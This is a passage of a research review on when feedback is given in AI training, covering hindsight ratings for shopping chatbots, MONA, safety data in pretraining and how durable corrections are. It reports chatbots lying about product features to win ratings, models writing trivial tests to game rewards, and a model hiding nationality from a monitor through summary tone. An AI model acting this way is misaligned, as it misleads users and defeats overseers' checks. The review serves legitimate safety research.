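The simulated shop sold ten kinds of product. Each conversation covered three options of one kind, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about the rest. The customer had one strict requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after each purchase.

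For each comparison, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and picked the service it found more satisfying. It made this pick before learning whether its purchases met its requirement in the immediate feedback setting, and after learning this in the hindsight feedback setting. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

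The score for the customer's real utility ranges from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Suppose she requires 8K resolution, and two televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860, while a third doesn't. The cheaper 8K television scores 1, the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77, and the third scores −1.

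Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of feedback, but real utility rose only with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained the chatbot against a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it directly on the comparisons.

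| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since −1 is the only negative score, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing, yet most of them gave the chatbot five out of five. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that none of them met her requirement.

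The agent that ran past the coin failed because its feedback, though correct, fitted two goals. Here, however, the immediate ratings rewarded the wrong goal, so more ratings of the same kind would only have taught that goal more thoroughly. Liang and colleagues also found this pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

### Real customers and other tests

The customers so far were simulated, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person asked one of two chatbots about a product, decided whether to buy it, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement they had been given, and everyone gave a second rating. To measure regret, the researchers then had buyers choose whether to keep or return the product.

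| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no sign that one chatbot was misleading its customers. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, though, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. Participants shopped to meet a requirement the researchers had assigned and did not spend their own money, so their regret may not match that of real buyers.

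Training on shopping conversations also affected how truthful the models were on other tasks. The table shows Llama-3-8B's results on two collections of tests, HaluEval and TrustLLM. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: spotting false answers | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval: spotting false summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
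| TrustLLM: average of four tests of false content | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM: refusing to reveal private data | 62% | 58% | 71% |

On HaluEval's yes-or-no questions, the model trained on immediate feedback did about as well as guessing. This suggests that it had learned something broader than how to sell televisions. The evidence that hindsight feedback improved on the original model is less consistent. The paper gives no margins of error for these tests, so a gain of one or two points could be chance.

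### Forecasts that the advice can change

Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating of advice is really a forecast. The customer rates the chatbot by how well she expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot's own words shape that expectation. Their argument compares two averages:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) · U(s, z)

Both sums run over possible states of the world, s, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The customer's state of mind after the conversation is z, and U(s, z) is the utility she can expect if she acts on it in state s. In the first formula, b is the probability she assigns to each state after listening to the chatbot. In the second, P is the probability the simulator assigns to each state using its own information, w.

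The advice affects z in both formulas, so it can change what the customer buys, but it can change how good the purchase seems only in the first. A developer can keep the simulator's probabilities independent of the conversation by leaving it out of the simulator's prompt.

Suppose a shop has no television with 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells the customer this, and she leaves with a utility of 0. A dishonest one convinces her that a particular television is 95% likely to have it. Ignoring price, she expects a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so immediate feedback favours the lie. If the simulator gives the television a 10% chance of having 8K, the expected utility is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × (−1) = −0.80, so hindsight feedback favours the honest answer.

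### When the simulator is wrong or stops too early

The simulator in this example was slightly wrong, since the television had no chance of meeting the requirement. The error did not matter, because honest advice scores higher whenever the simulator's probability is below 50%. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama-2-7B, the model they were training, simulate the outcomes. With PPO, real utility was 0.12, not much below the 0.18 with the larger simulator and far above the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

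A simulator that is independent of the chatbot can still make harmful errors. If it gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K, recommending the television would earn an expected 0.20, more than honest advice would. Training would then reward the chatbot for steering customers towards whatever the simulator overrates, even though the chatbot could not have caused the error. Random errors might partly average out over many conversations, but a consistent bias in favour of one brand would not.

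The simulated customer can also learn too little about the outcome. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. She bought it, for a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81. A customer who learns only about her own purchase would be satisfied, because the dishwasher has the racks she wanted. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback, which they call partial hindsight, may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. They also tested giving the customer full information, but real buyers rarely learn about all the options they didn't buy.

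Harm that appears after years is harder to deal with. A bad pension plan may look fine for decades, so waiting for the real outcome would make the feedback useless for training. A simulation could cover those decades in minutes, but it has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, its estimate of the difference in value between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

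Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The limit shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but it can shrink slowly. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a one-year simulation could still miss up to 88% of the largest possible difference, a five-year simulation up to 54%, and a twenty-year simulation up to 9%.

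The proof also assumes that the simulated years are accurate. It is much easier to simulate whether a television has a listed feature than how a pension plan will perform over twenty years. Liang and colleagues recognise that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and suggest that future work explore simulations that adapt to the situation.

### Approval without the outcome

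Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, an overseer judges each action by the effects she expects it to have, before she knows what happens. They want to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which the steps of a plan together earn an undeserved reward that no single step would earn alone.

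In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the reward that follows it. At step i, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval, Aᵢ:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Training is therefore short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead because the overseer approves of actions she expects to be useful later. TAMER, the method for learning from live ratings, was short-sighted for much the same reason.

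Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which earns a reward equal to the fraction of those tests it passes. The tests themselves earn 0.1 for being correct, whether they are thorough or trivial. The agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. In ordinary training with no discounting, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial ones to 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier.

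Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. After ordinary training, it often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less measured reward but did better on tests the researchers had kept aside. Both models had received the same rewards at each step, so rating steps separately, as is done with a language model's reasoning, does not prevent the problem if earlier steps are still credited with later reward.

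### A nationality hidden in a summary

In another experiment, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first summarised an application, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on its summary. The researchers had made up the data so that the "right" decision always matched nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. Accepting applicants whose income exceeded their expenses and rejecting the rest would have given the "right" decision only 70% of the time.

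A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than that, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively, for example by stressing that their credit history was missing, and then to reject applicants with negative summaries. With MONA, it scored about 0.4. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

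The researchers then changed where the approval came from. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision turned out. The trained model received no reward from its own later steps, but it again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because a negative tone also influenced the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues cite this result as an example of hindsight feedback going wrong, and they conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to.

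### What approval costs

An agent trained this way can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. One of AlphaGo's moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move, because the overseer would have had no reason to approve of it.

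The agent can still become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from the next situation onwards, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. It compares all the available actions by the expert's standards, and may find one the expert would not have thought of. If approval instead reflects the best possible play, the agent will play as well as possible, but few real overseers could provide such approval.

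Developers can also compromise by letting reward flow back over a limited number of steps. The researchers tested this in a small grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. Letting reward flow back further made the agent more likely to block the camera. When approval was noisy, the agent needed reward to flow back over more steps to do the task well, but some limits still gave good results without cheating. In a real task, nobody would know in advance how many steps a cheat requires, so a safe limit would be hard to choose.

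Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, which they considered too weak to justify the loss of performance.

In the grid world, the researchers could calculate the right approval exactly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval from a program that had learned from examples. The program estimated the probability that each action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to cheating, and its approval was the difference between the two. The first two rows of the table come from data released by the original researchers, so they are not an independent replication.

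| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent did neither in about 88% of cases. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. This agent trained for only 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiment, and most versions of the new experiment ran only once. More training might have made the agent more useful or taught it to cheat. The result shows that good approval is hard to replace, but it is weak evidence that imperfect approval is safe. Heath leaves it to future work to test approval based on simulated outcomes, the kind closest to hindsight ratings.

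### Where the two approaches part

Liang and colleagues show the rater an outcome before she judges, because the system's words can give her false expectations. Farquhar and colleagues keep outcomes out of training, because the system can manipulate them, and rely on the overseer's foresight instead. They discuss RLHS and describe the flattery it is meant to prevent as single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not address. They would rather deal with it by helping people judge each step better.

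In both the shop and the loan office, the system writes something that influences another party's decision, and the result of that decision becomes the feedback. The shop's score measured what the customer wanted, so it was right to reward the chatbot for steering her towards a good result, but the loan office's score rewarded discrimination. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the outcome score can be trusted, and rating the advice after its outcome is known does not correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

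Approval would not necessarily have solved the problem in the shop either. If the customer had been the overseer, her approval would have been another immediate rating, open to the same lies. An overseer with the product list could have spotted a false claim about 8K resolution before any purchase. Liang and colleagues did not test immediate ratings from someone with the list, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the benefit came from seeing the outcome and how much from knowing the facts.

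Hindsight ratings suit advice whose results are soon clear and easy to check, such as which restaurant or laptop to choose, especially when the person receiving it knows less than the system. Approval suits long tasks where someone can judge each step and the agent can influence how its work is later measured, for example by writing its own tests. For a pension plan, approval from an expert who knows how similar plans have performed seems safer than a twenty-year simulation, though the expert could also miss a harm that nobody has seen before.

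Simple versions of both methods fail on some tasks. Heath gives the example of recommendation systems that gradually change what people like in order to keep them watching. A viewer whose tastes have changed this way may be satisfied in hindsight, because the system has influenced the standard she judges it by. Training the system on an overseer's approval of each recommendation would remove the incentive to plan such a change, but the overseer would still have to distinguish what is good for the viewer from what holds her attention.

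## Corrections early or late in a language model's training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns to copy example answers to requests. Preference training, which uses comparisons of answers, often follows. Later, the developers or their customers may fine-tune the model again for a particular purpose, such as solving maths problems. Corrections usually begin with instruction tuning, when the model has already learned from a great deal of harmful text. Several groups have tested whether corrections work better, or last longer, if they begin during pretraining.

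### Safety data during pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They added safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. The safety data came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, who scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. There were three main kinds:

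- Rewritten text keeps the facts of a harmful page but adds context and explains the risks. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- Refusal examples turn the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and an assistant declines and gives a reason. Related texts make the same moral points in the style of an educational website.
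- A warning tag, inserted at about 5% of the positions in a harmful text, marks it as potentially unsafe.

The tag is verification feedback, and the other two kinds are elaborated feedback. All three kinds concern text from the web, because the model has not yet done anything that needs correcting.

The tag also makes a safety-aware search possible, which Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam. The model keeps several possible continuations of its answer. At each step, the search checks how likely the tag is to come next in each one and discards the half where it is most likely. The table shows which starting point made Sam and colleagues' models safest, with and without this search.

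| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths problems | About 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn ordinary language and facts before it can use safety data well. They also suggest that SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the tag and harmful text, which has the most time to form if the tags appear from the start. In support of this second explanation, they found that a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most cleanly using the internal activations of models that had seen tags from the start. Both explanations are hypotheses, however, and the second doesn't fit the results for adversarial prompts.

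Start time had only a slight effect on needless refusals. Under ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied with slightly more harmless requests. With SafeBeam, these models refused slightly more harmless requests, but more of their answers were helpful.

Models that received safety data from the start of training averaged 37.2% on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average was 36.7% when safety data began 20% of the way through training, 35.6% when it began at 60%, and 36.1% for models that never received it. Much of the difference came from a trivia test, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%, in the same order. Rewriting harmful pages may preserve facts that a filter would remove.

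Models that never received safety data were the least safe after pretraining, although they had trained only on safe text. Maini and colleagues had already found something similar when they measured how often models complied with harmful requests after instruction tuning and further training on maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
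| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusal examples as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

They think a model that has never encountered harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it. In their figures, the refusal examples lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although they say moral education brought the largest gain.

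### Timing or quantity

In Sam and colleagues' experiment, models that started on safety data earlier also got more of it. The mix included safety data for 600 billion tokens when it was introduced at the start of pretraining, 480 billion when it was introduced 20% of the way through, and 240 billion at 60%. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. That rules out more always being better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when it arrives. The reported spread in the safety results comes from sampling answers repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the pretraining.

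The experiment also doesn't test the late correction of a bad habit, since the models with a late start had trained only on safe text until then. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing that in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer, instead of human judges, rated each sentence for offensive content or personal details. In the most successful method, a marker before each sentence labelled it good or bad. The model learned from both kinds of sentence, and the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker to get acceptable text.

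The scorer gave text from a model with ordinary pretraining an average 1.4% probability of being offensive, compared with 0.1% for a model trained with markers throughout. Other models had ordinary pretraining first and markers only later. Text from these models contained 1.8 personal details per 1,000 characters when markers were used for the last half of training and 2.3 when they were used for the last tenth, compared with 1.3 for the model trained with markers throughout. An automated search for prompts that draw out personal details took ten rounds to make that last model do as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

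Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the start than to learn bad behaviour and then try to unlearn it. But the model trained with markers throughout received twice as much feedback as one comparison model and about ten times as much as the other. The researchers say the benefit is closely tied to the amount of feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment how much an early start helps by itself.

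### The same data at different times

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, taught small models about music, then fine-tuned them on chemistry texts to see how much they forgot. Each model saw the same music texts once, some mixed into pretraining and the rest in a separate stage afterwards. Moving more of these texts into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music texts before the chemistry fine-tuning, but better after it.

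In another experiment, the researchers dropped the fixed limit and let every model finish learning the music texts in the separate stage. The models then did about equally well, whether or not they had seen the texts in pretraining, but those that had seen more of them forgot less later. A test straight after training would not have shown this benefit. The material was music rather than safety, and "early" only meant before the separate stage.

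In one experiment, a language model kept more of its refusals of harmful requests when safety text came later in its pretraining. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of web text. One version got the safety text first and the other got it last. Both then had the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training for helpfulness, which made them refuse less often. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 21 percentage points when the safety text had come last and by 36 when it had come first.

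These results are compatible with Feng and colleagues' if material helps when it comes before instruction tuning, but later training on other text can undo its effect. The music texts were mixed in throughout pretraining, while the safety text came first and was followed by 500 million tokens of web text.

The protection Lu and colleagues found had drawbacks. In their main experiment, the model with safety text at the end also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on tests of ability. The protection shrank when the same amount of safety text followed more pretraining. Compared with ending on web text, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusals when it equalled 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at 0.0125%. A developer with trillions of tokens of pretraining would probably need far more than 500 million tokens of safety text.

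Experiments on larger models also suggest that safety data can come late in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included invented documents about AI systems behaving well. They then gave the models questions with two options, one of them harmful, such as deceiving the developers. Before instruction tuning, the documents reduced the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. After the same instruction and preference training, models that had seen the documents throughout pretraining chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for models that saw about a tenth as many documents, all in the last 1% of pretraining. Each version was trained only once, so the two-point gap may be due to chance.

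*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage for midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. A trained behaviour survived later training better after midtraining than after fine-tuning alone.

### Removing a habit or covering it

If fine-tuning only suppresses a bad behaviour, further training may bring it back. Maini and colleagues found that models with and without safety data in pretraining looked about equally safe after instruction tuning, and differed clearly only after further training on maths. After the maths training, a model that had seen the warning tag only in instruction tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for a model that had seen tags in pretraining. They sum this up as "alignment is not unlearning". However, the 8% figure is for their full system,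 which also included rewritten text and refusal examples, so these may explain some of the difference.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity". They compare the model to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further:

(size of dataset) × (change in the model's fit to that dataset) ≈ constant

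If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, a small amount of new training disturbs what the model learned from fine-tuning about 1,000 times as much as what it learned from pretraining. In experiments, this tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But the proof treats the model as if it learned from all the datasets together, ignoring the order of training, so it explains why a small correction is fragile but not why a late one would be.

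He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this by deliberately training a 20-billion-parameter model to give a wrong answer whenever the prompt hinted at one. They then corrected the model in different ways and trained it on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to hints. The table shows how often a hint switched the model from the right answer to the hinted wrong one.

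| Correction | Before | After correction | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying good answers | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.3% | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| Recovering from bad answers | 70.3% | 2.0% | 4.1% |

The last method, from He and colleagues, starts some practice attempts partway through a bad answer so the model learns to recover. It uses the same idea as DAgger, that a learner needs corrections in the situations where it fails.

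The habit returned only in part, with all the final rates well below 70.3% and also below the 26.1% of the original model, which had never been trained to follow hints. The partial return could even be a drift towards the original model's tendency. In a smaller model that had copied good answers, the rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%. A different habit, giving harmful advice on many subjects, hardly returned after unrelated training. Whether correction removes a habit therefore seems to depend on the habit, the model and the method.

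Early exposure to bad examples doesn't always make a model harder to correct. Tice and colleagues gave one model extra documents about AI systems that misbehave, which raised its rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%. After instruction and preference training, it made fewer harmful choices than the model that had not seen those documents. The researchers suggest that the early examples may have made it easier for later training to target the bad behaviour.

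### Values that persist

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that models took on political subjects such as immigration. In one model, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 during instruction tuning, nearly all of it in the first 9% of that stage. Standard preference training then changed positions much less. The preferred and rejected answers in its data usually expressed almost the same values, so the comparisons contained little information about which values to hold. Preference training did change the models' positions when the paired answers expressed clearly different values. Early values may therefore persist partly because later feedback fits them as well as it fits the alternatives.

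Even feedback about the values themselves may not change them, depending on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions that most US Democrats and most US Republicans answered differently. They first used instruction tuning to make 11 copies of a model lean towards one party or the other by different amounts, then trained the copies again on a new mix of answers. More instruction tuning on a roughly even mix made every copy balanced. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on an even mix left the copies close to their leanings after the first round.

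The standard formula for DPO suggests why. For two answers A and B, ideal training would give

odds of A after = odds of A before × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

where r is the reward that the comparisons imply and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If half of the comparisons favour each answer, the two rewards are equal and the odds don't change. A model that starts at 9 to 1 stays at 9 to 1. Instruction tuning on the same mix would move it to 1 to 1, because it copies the proportions in the data. To balance a strongly partisan model with DPO, Liu and colleagues needed a clear majority of answers from the other party.

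With GRPO, some models never became balanced, whatever the mix. If all of a model's answers to a question support the same party, they earn the same score, so the training has no difference in scores to use.

Models that ended up with the same leaning could also differ in how easily it could be overridden. In one test, Liu and colleagues tried to override Republican-leaning models' preferences without further training. Models that had leaned Republican since the first round flipped 2% of their answers, compared with 10% for those that had been neutral at first.

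## Which explanations of the human results apply to machines

Psychologists have attributed the effects of feedback timing on people to spacing, forgotten mistakes, lost attention, interrupted comprehension and dependence on feedback. Each explanation assumes something about the learner, such as that its memory fades or its attention wanders, which may not be true of a machine.

Which explanations apply to a language model depends largely on whether it learns from a correction by changing its weights (in-weight learning) or only by reading the correction in its prompt (in-context learning).

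### Spacing and overwriting

Neural networks do forget, because later training changes weights that earlier learning depends on. Suppose a robot calculates how carefully to carry an object by adding one weight if the object is a cup and another if it is full. The total should be 1 for a full cup and 0 for an empty one. Both weights start at zero, and each lesson adjusts the weights it involves equally until the total is correct.

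| Lesson | "Cup" weight | "Full" weight | Caution with full cup | Caution with empty cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Empty cup | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full cup again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Empty cup again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The lessons don't conflict, since weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy both. But the lesson about empty cups lowers a weight that the lesson about full cups had raised, which undoes half of the full-cup lesson. Alternating between them halves the remaining error each time. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) describes the same effect in a network that mastered two tasks when their examples were mixed, but lost the first when it learned them one after the other.

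Language models forget in a similar way. *Hubble* (2025) repeated some passages 256 times during training. The models' memory of these passages peaked at the last repetition and then declined, and they remembered passages that appeared only early in training less well than those that appeared only late. But forgetting may slow with practice. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models memorised one random string after another and forgot the old ones more slowly as the number of strings grew.

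Spaced repetition should therefore help a machine too, though perhaps not for the same reason it helps people. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) simulated a memory whose contents degrade with age. The memory retained 99% of items after widely spaced repetitions and 23% after closely spaced ones, but only because wide spacing put the last repetition nearer the test. Metcalfe, Kornell and Finn's experiment showed that the recency of the last repetition can't be the whole explanation in people.

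*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) tested spacing in language models with a scheduling algorithm designed for human memory. Each stored text has its own review interval, counted in training steps. If the model predicts the text well, the next review comes after a longer gap. After a bad prediction, it comes at the next step. The researchers trained two models on recent Wikipedia text and then asked them about older Wikipedia text.

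| Training | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| With random old text | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| With scheduled old text | 49.0% | 51.6% |

The smaller model's results are hard to interpret. The questions were multiple-choice, and guessing would give 25% if they had the usual four options. The model's score of 11.7% therefore suggests that, besides any forgetting, it had stopped answering in the expected form. Its gain from scheduling also depended on the share of old text. In a separate test, it scored 49.6% with 20% old text, but less than 24% with 5% or 35%. The larger model's results are more believable and show a smaller benefit from scheduling.

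Neither result is a reason to delay a correction. Late feedback serves as a student's second study session, but a developer can collect a correction immediately, store it, and replay it at any interval. Atreya and colleagues also did not test whether the best gap between repetitions grows with the time until the test, as *Distributed practice in verbal recall tasks* found in people.

In-context learning can favour a different order of examples from learning by weight changes. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) had networks sort items into two categories. Networks that learned by changing their weights did better when examples of the two categories were mixed. A network that learned from examples in its input did better when the examples came one category at a time, as people do when a simple rule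 separates the categories. That network's preference came from being trained on examples in this order, but existing language models showed a similar preference on another task.

Kulhavy and Anderson's idea that delay lets a learner forget a mistake does not apply to a network's weights. Giving a wrong answer does not change the weights, so they hold no trace of the error that could fade before the correction arrives. In a prompt, the wrong answer stays in the text until somebody removes it, so delay alone does not erase it.

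### Lost attention and interruption

A student may never open feedback that arrives a week late, but a training program will process all of it if someone kept a record of the system's inputs and actions.

Old records can cause a different problem, because the model may no longer behave as it did when it produced them. Some reinforcement learning systems keep training while the model is still writing new attempts, so they count how many updates separate each attempt from the current model. *Li²SAO* (2026) discards attempts that exceed a set number of updates, since training on very old ones can become unstable. Whether old data must be discarded depends on the method. DAgger keeps all of its earlier data, because the expert's action is still right for the situation in which she gave it.

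A short lag seems to do little harm. *DORA* (2026) analysed 365,120 responses and found that those spanning a weight update were correct slightly less often than the others (55.6% against 58.9%). They were also longer, which suggests harder problems, and the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. But the comparison measures the quality of the responses, not how much the model learned from them.

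Interrupted comprehension has no obvious counterpart when training waits until the model has finished its answer. Even changing the weights in the middle of an answer may be harmless. The model keeps the text it has written and continues from it with the new weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) did this to avoid leaving processors idle, and reports that training became up to four times faster "without hurting accuracy". *PipelineRL* (2025) discusses the risk that stored intermediate calculations still come from the old weights, but a system can recompute them.

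Adding a correction to the prompt while the model is reasoning is closer to interrupting a reader. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, gave open-weight models maths and programming problems with a wrong or missing detail, then supplied the right one partway through the models' reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and generally fell most when the correction came late. Roughly 80% of the errors came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model writes that the correction may be wrong and continues with the original problem. One model family rarely did this.

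Adding a sentence in the model's own voice saying that the update really came from the user removed the problem on the easier maths tests, but not on the hardest one or on programming. Interrupted readers struggle because their working memory is limited, but these models often failed to use the correction even though they still had the whole text. So while saving explanations for the end may help readers, an earlier correction usually worked better for these models than a later one.

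### Dependence on help

The evidence that people become dependent on feedback is mixed. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balancing task with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts, and only the 67% group improved. The paper presents this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but dependence alone would not explain why the 33% group failed to improve.

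The evidence is clearer in artificial agents. An agent in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (2017) learned to reach a goal by following a teacher, but was "quite lost" without the teacher. When the researchers hid the teacher increasingly often during training, the agent learned to reach the goal alone.

*Good Time to Ask* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) measured how different amounts of help affected an agent searching simulated kitchens for objects such as an apple. The agent could ask whether the object was in view and, if so, where. The table shows how often it succeeded in familiar kitchens with familiar objects.

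| Help during training | Tested without help | Tested with help |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.2% | – |
| In 25% of searches | 40.6% | 51.6% |
| In 75% of searches | 33.9% | 72.1% |
| Always | 4.8% | 70.9% |

The agent trained with constant help did far worse on its own than the one trained with none. Part of this may be due to unfamiliarity, because the agents trained with occasional help also received a signal indicating whether the teacher was there. Occasional help was not always better than none either, since the agent trained without help did best, with 11.9%, when both the kitchen and the object were new and no help was available.

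Help can also be necessary at first. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) used a game like the one in which Shah and colleagues' agent followed its partner in the wrong order. Without an expert to watch, agents learned only to avoid the spheres. With an expert that came and went, they first learned to follow it, then to remember the route after it left, and finally to find the route themselves. Agents whose expert was always present were worse at remembering the route.

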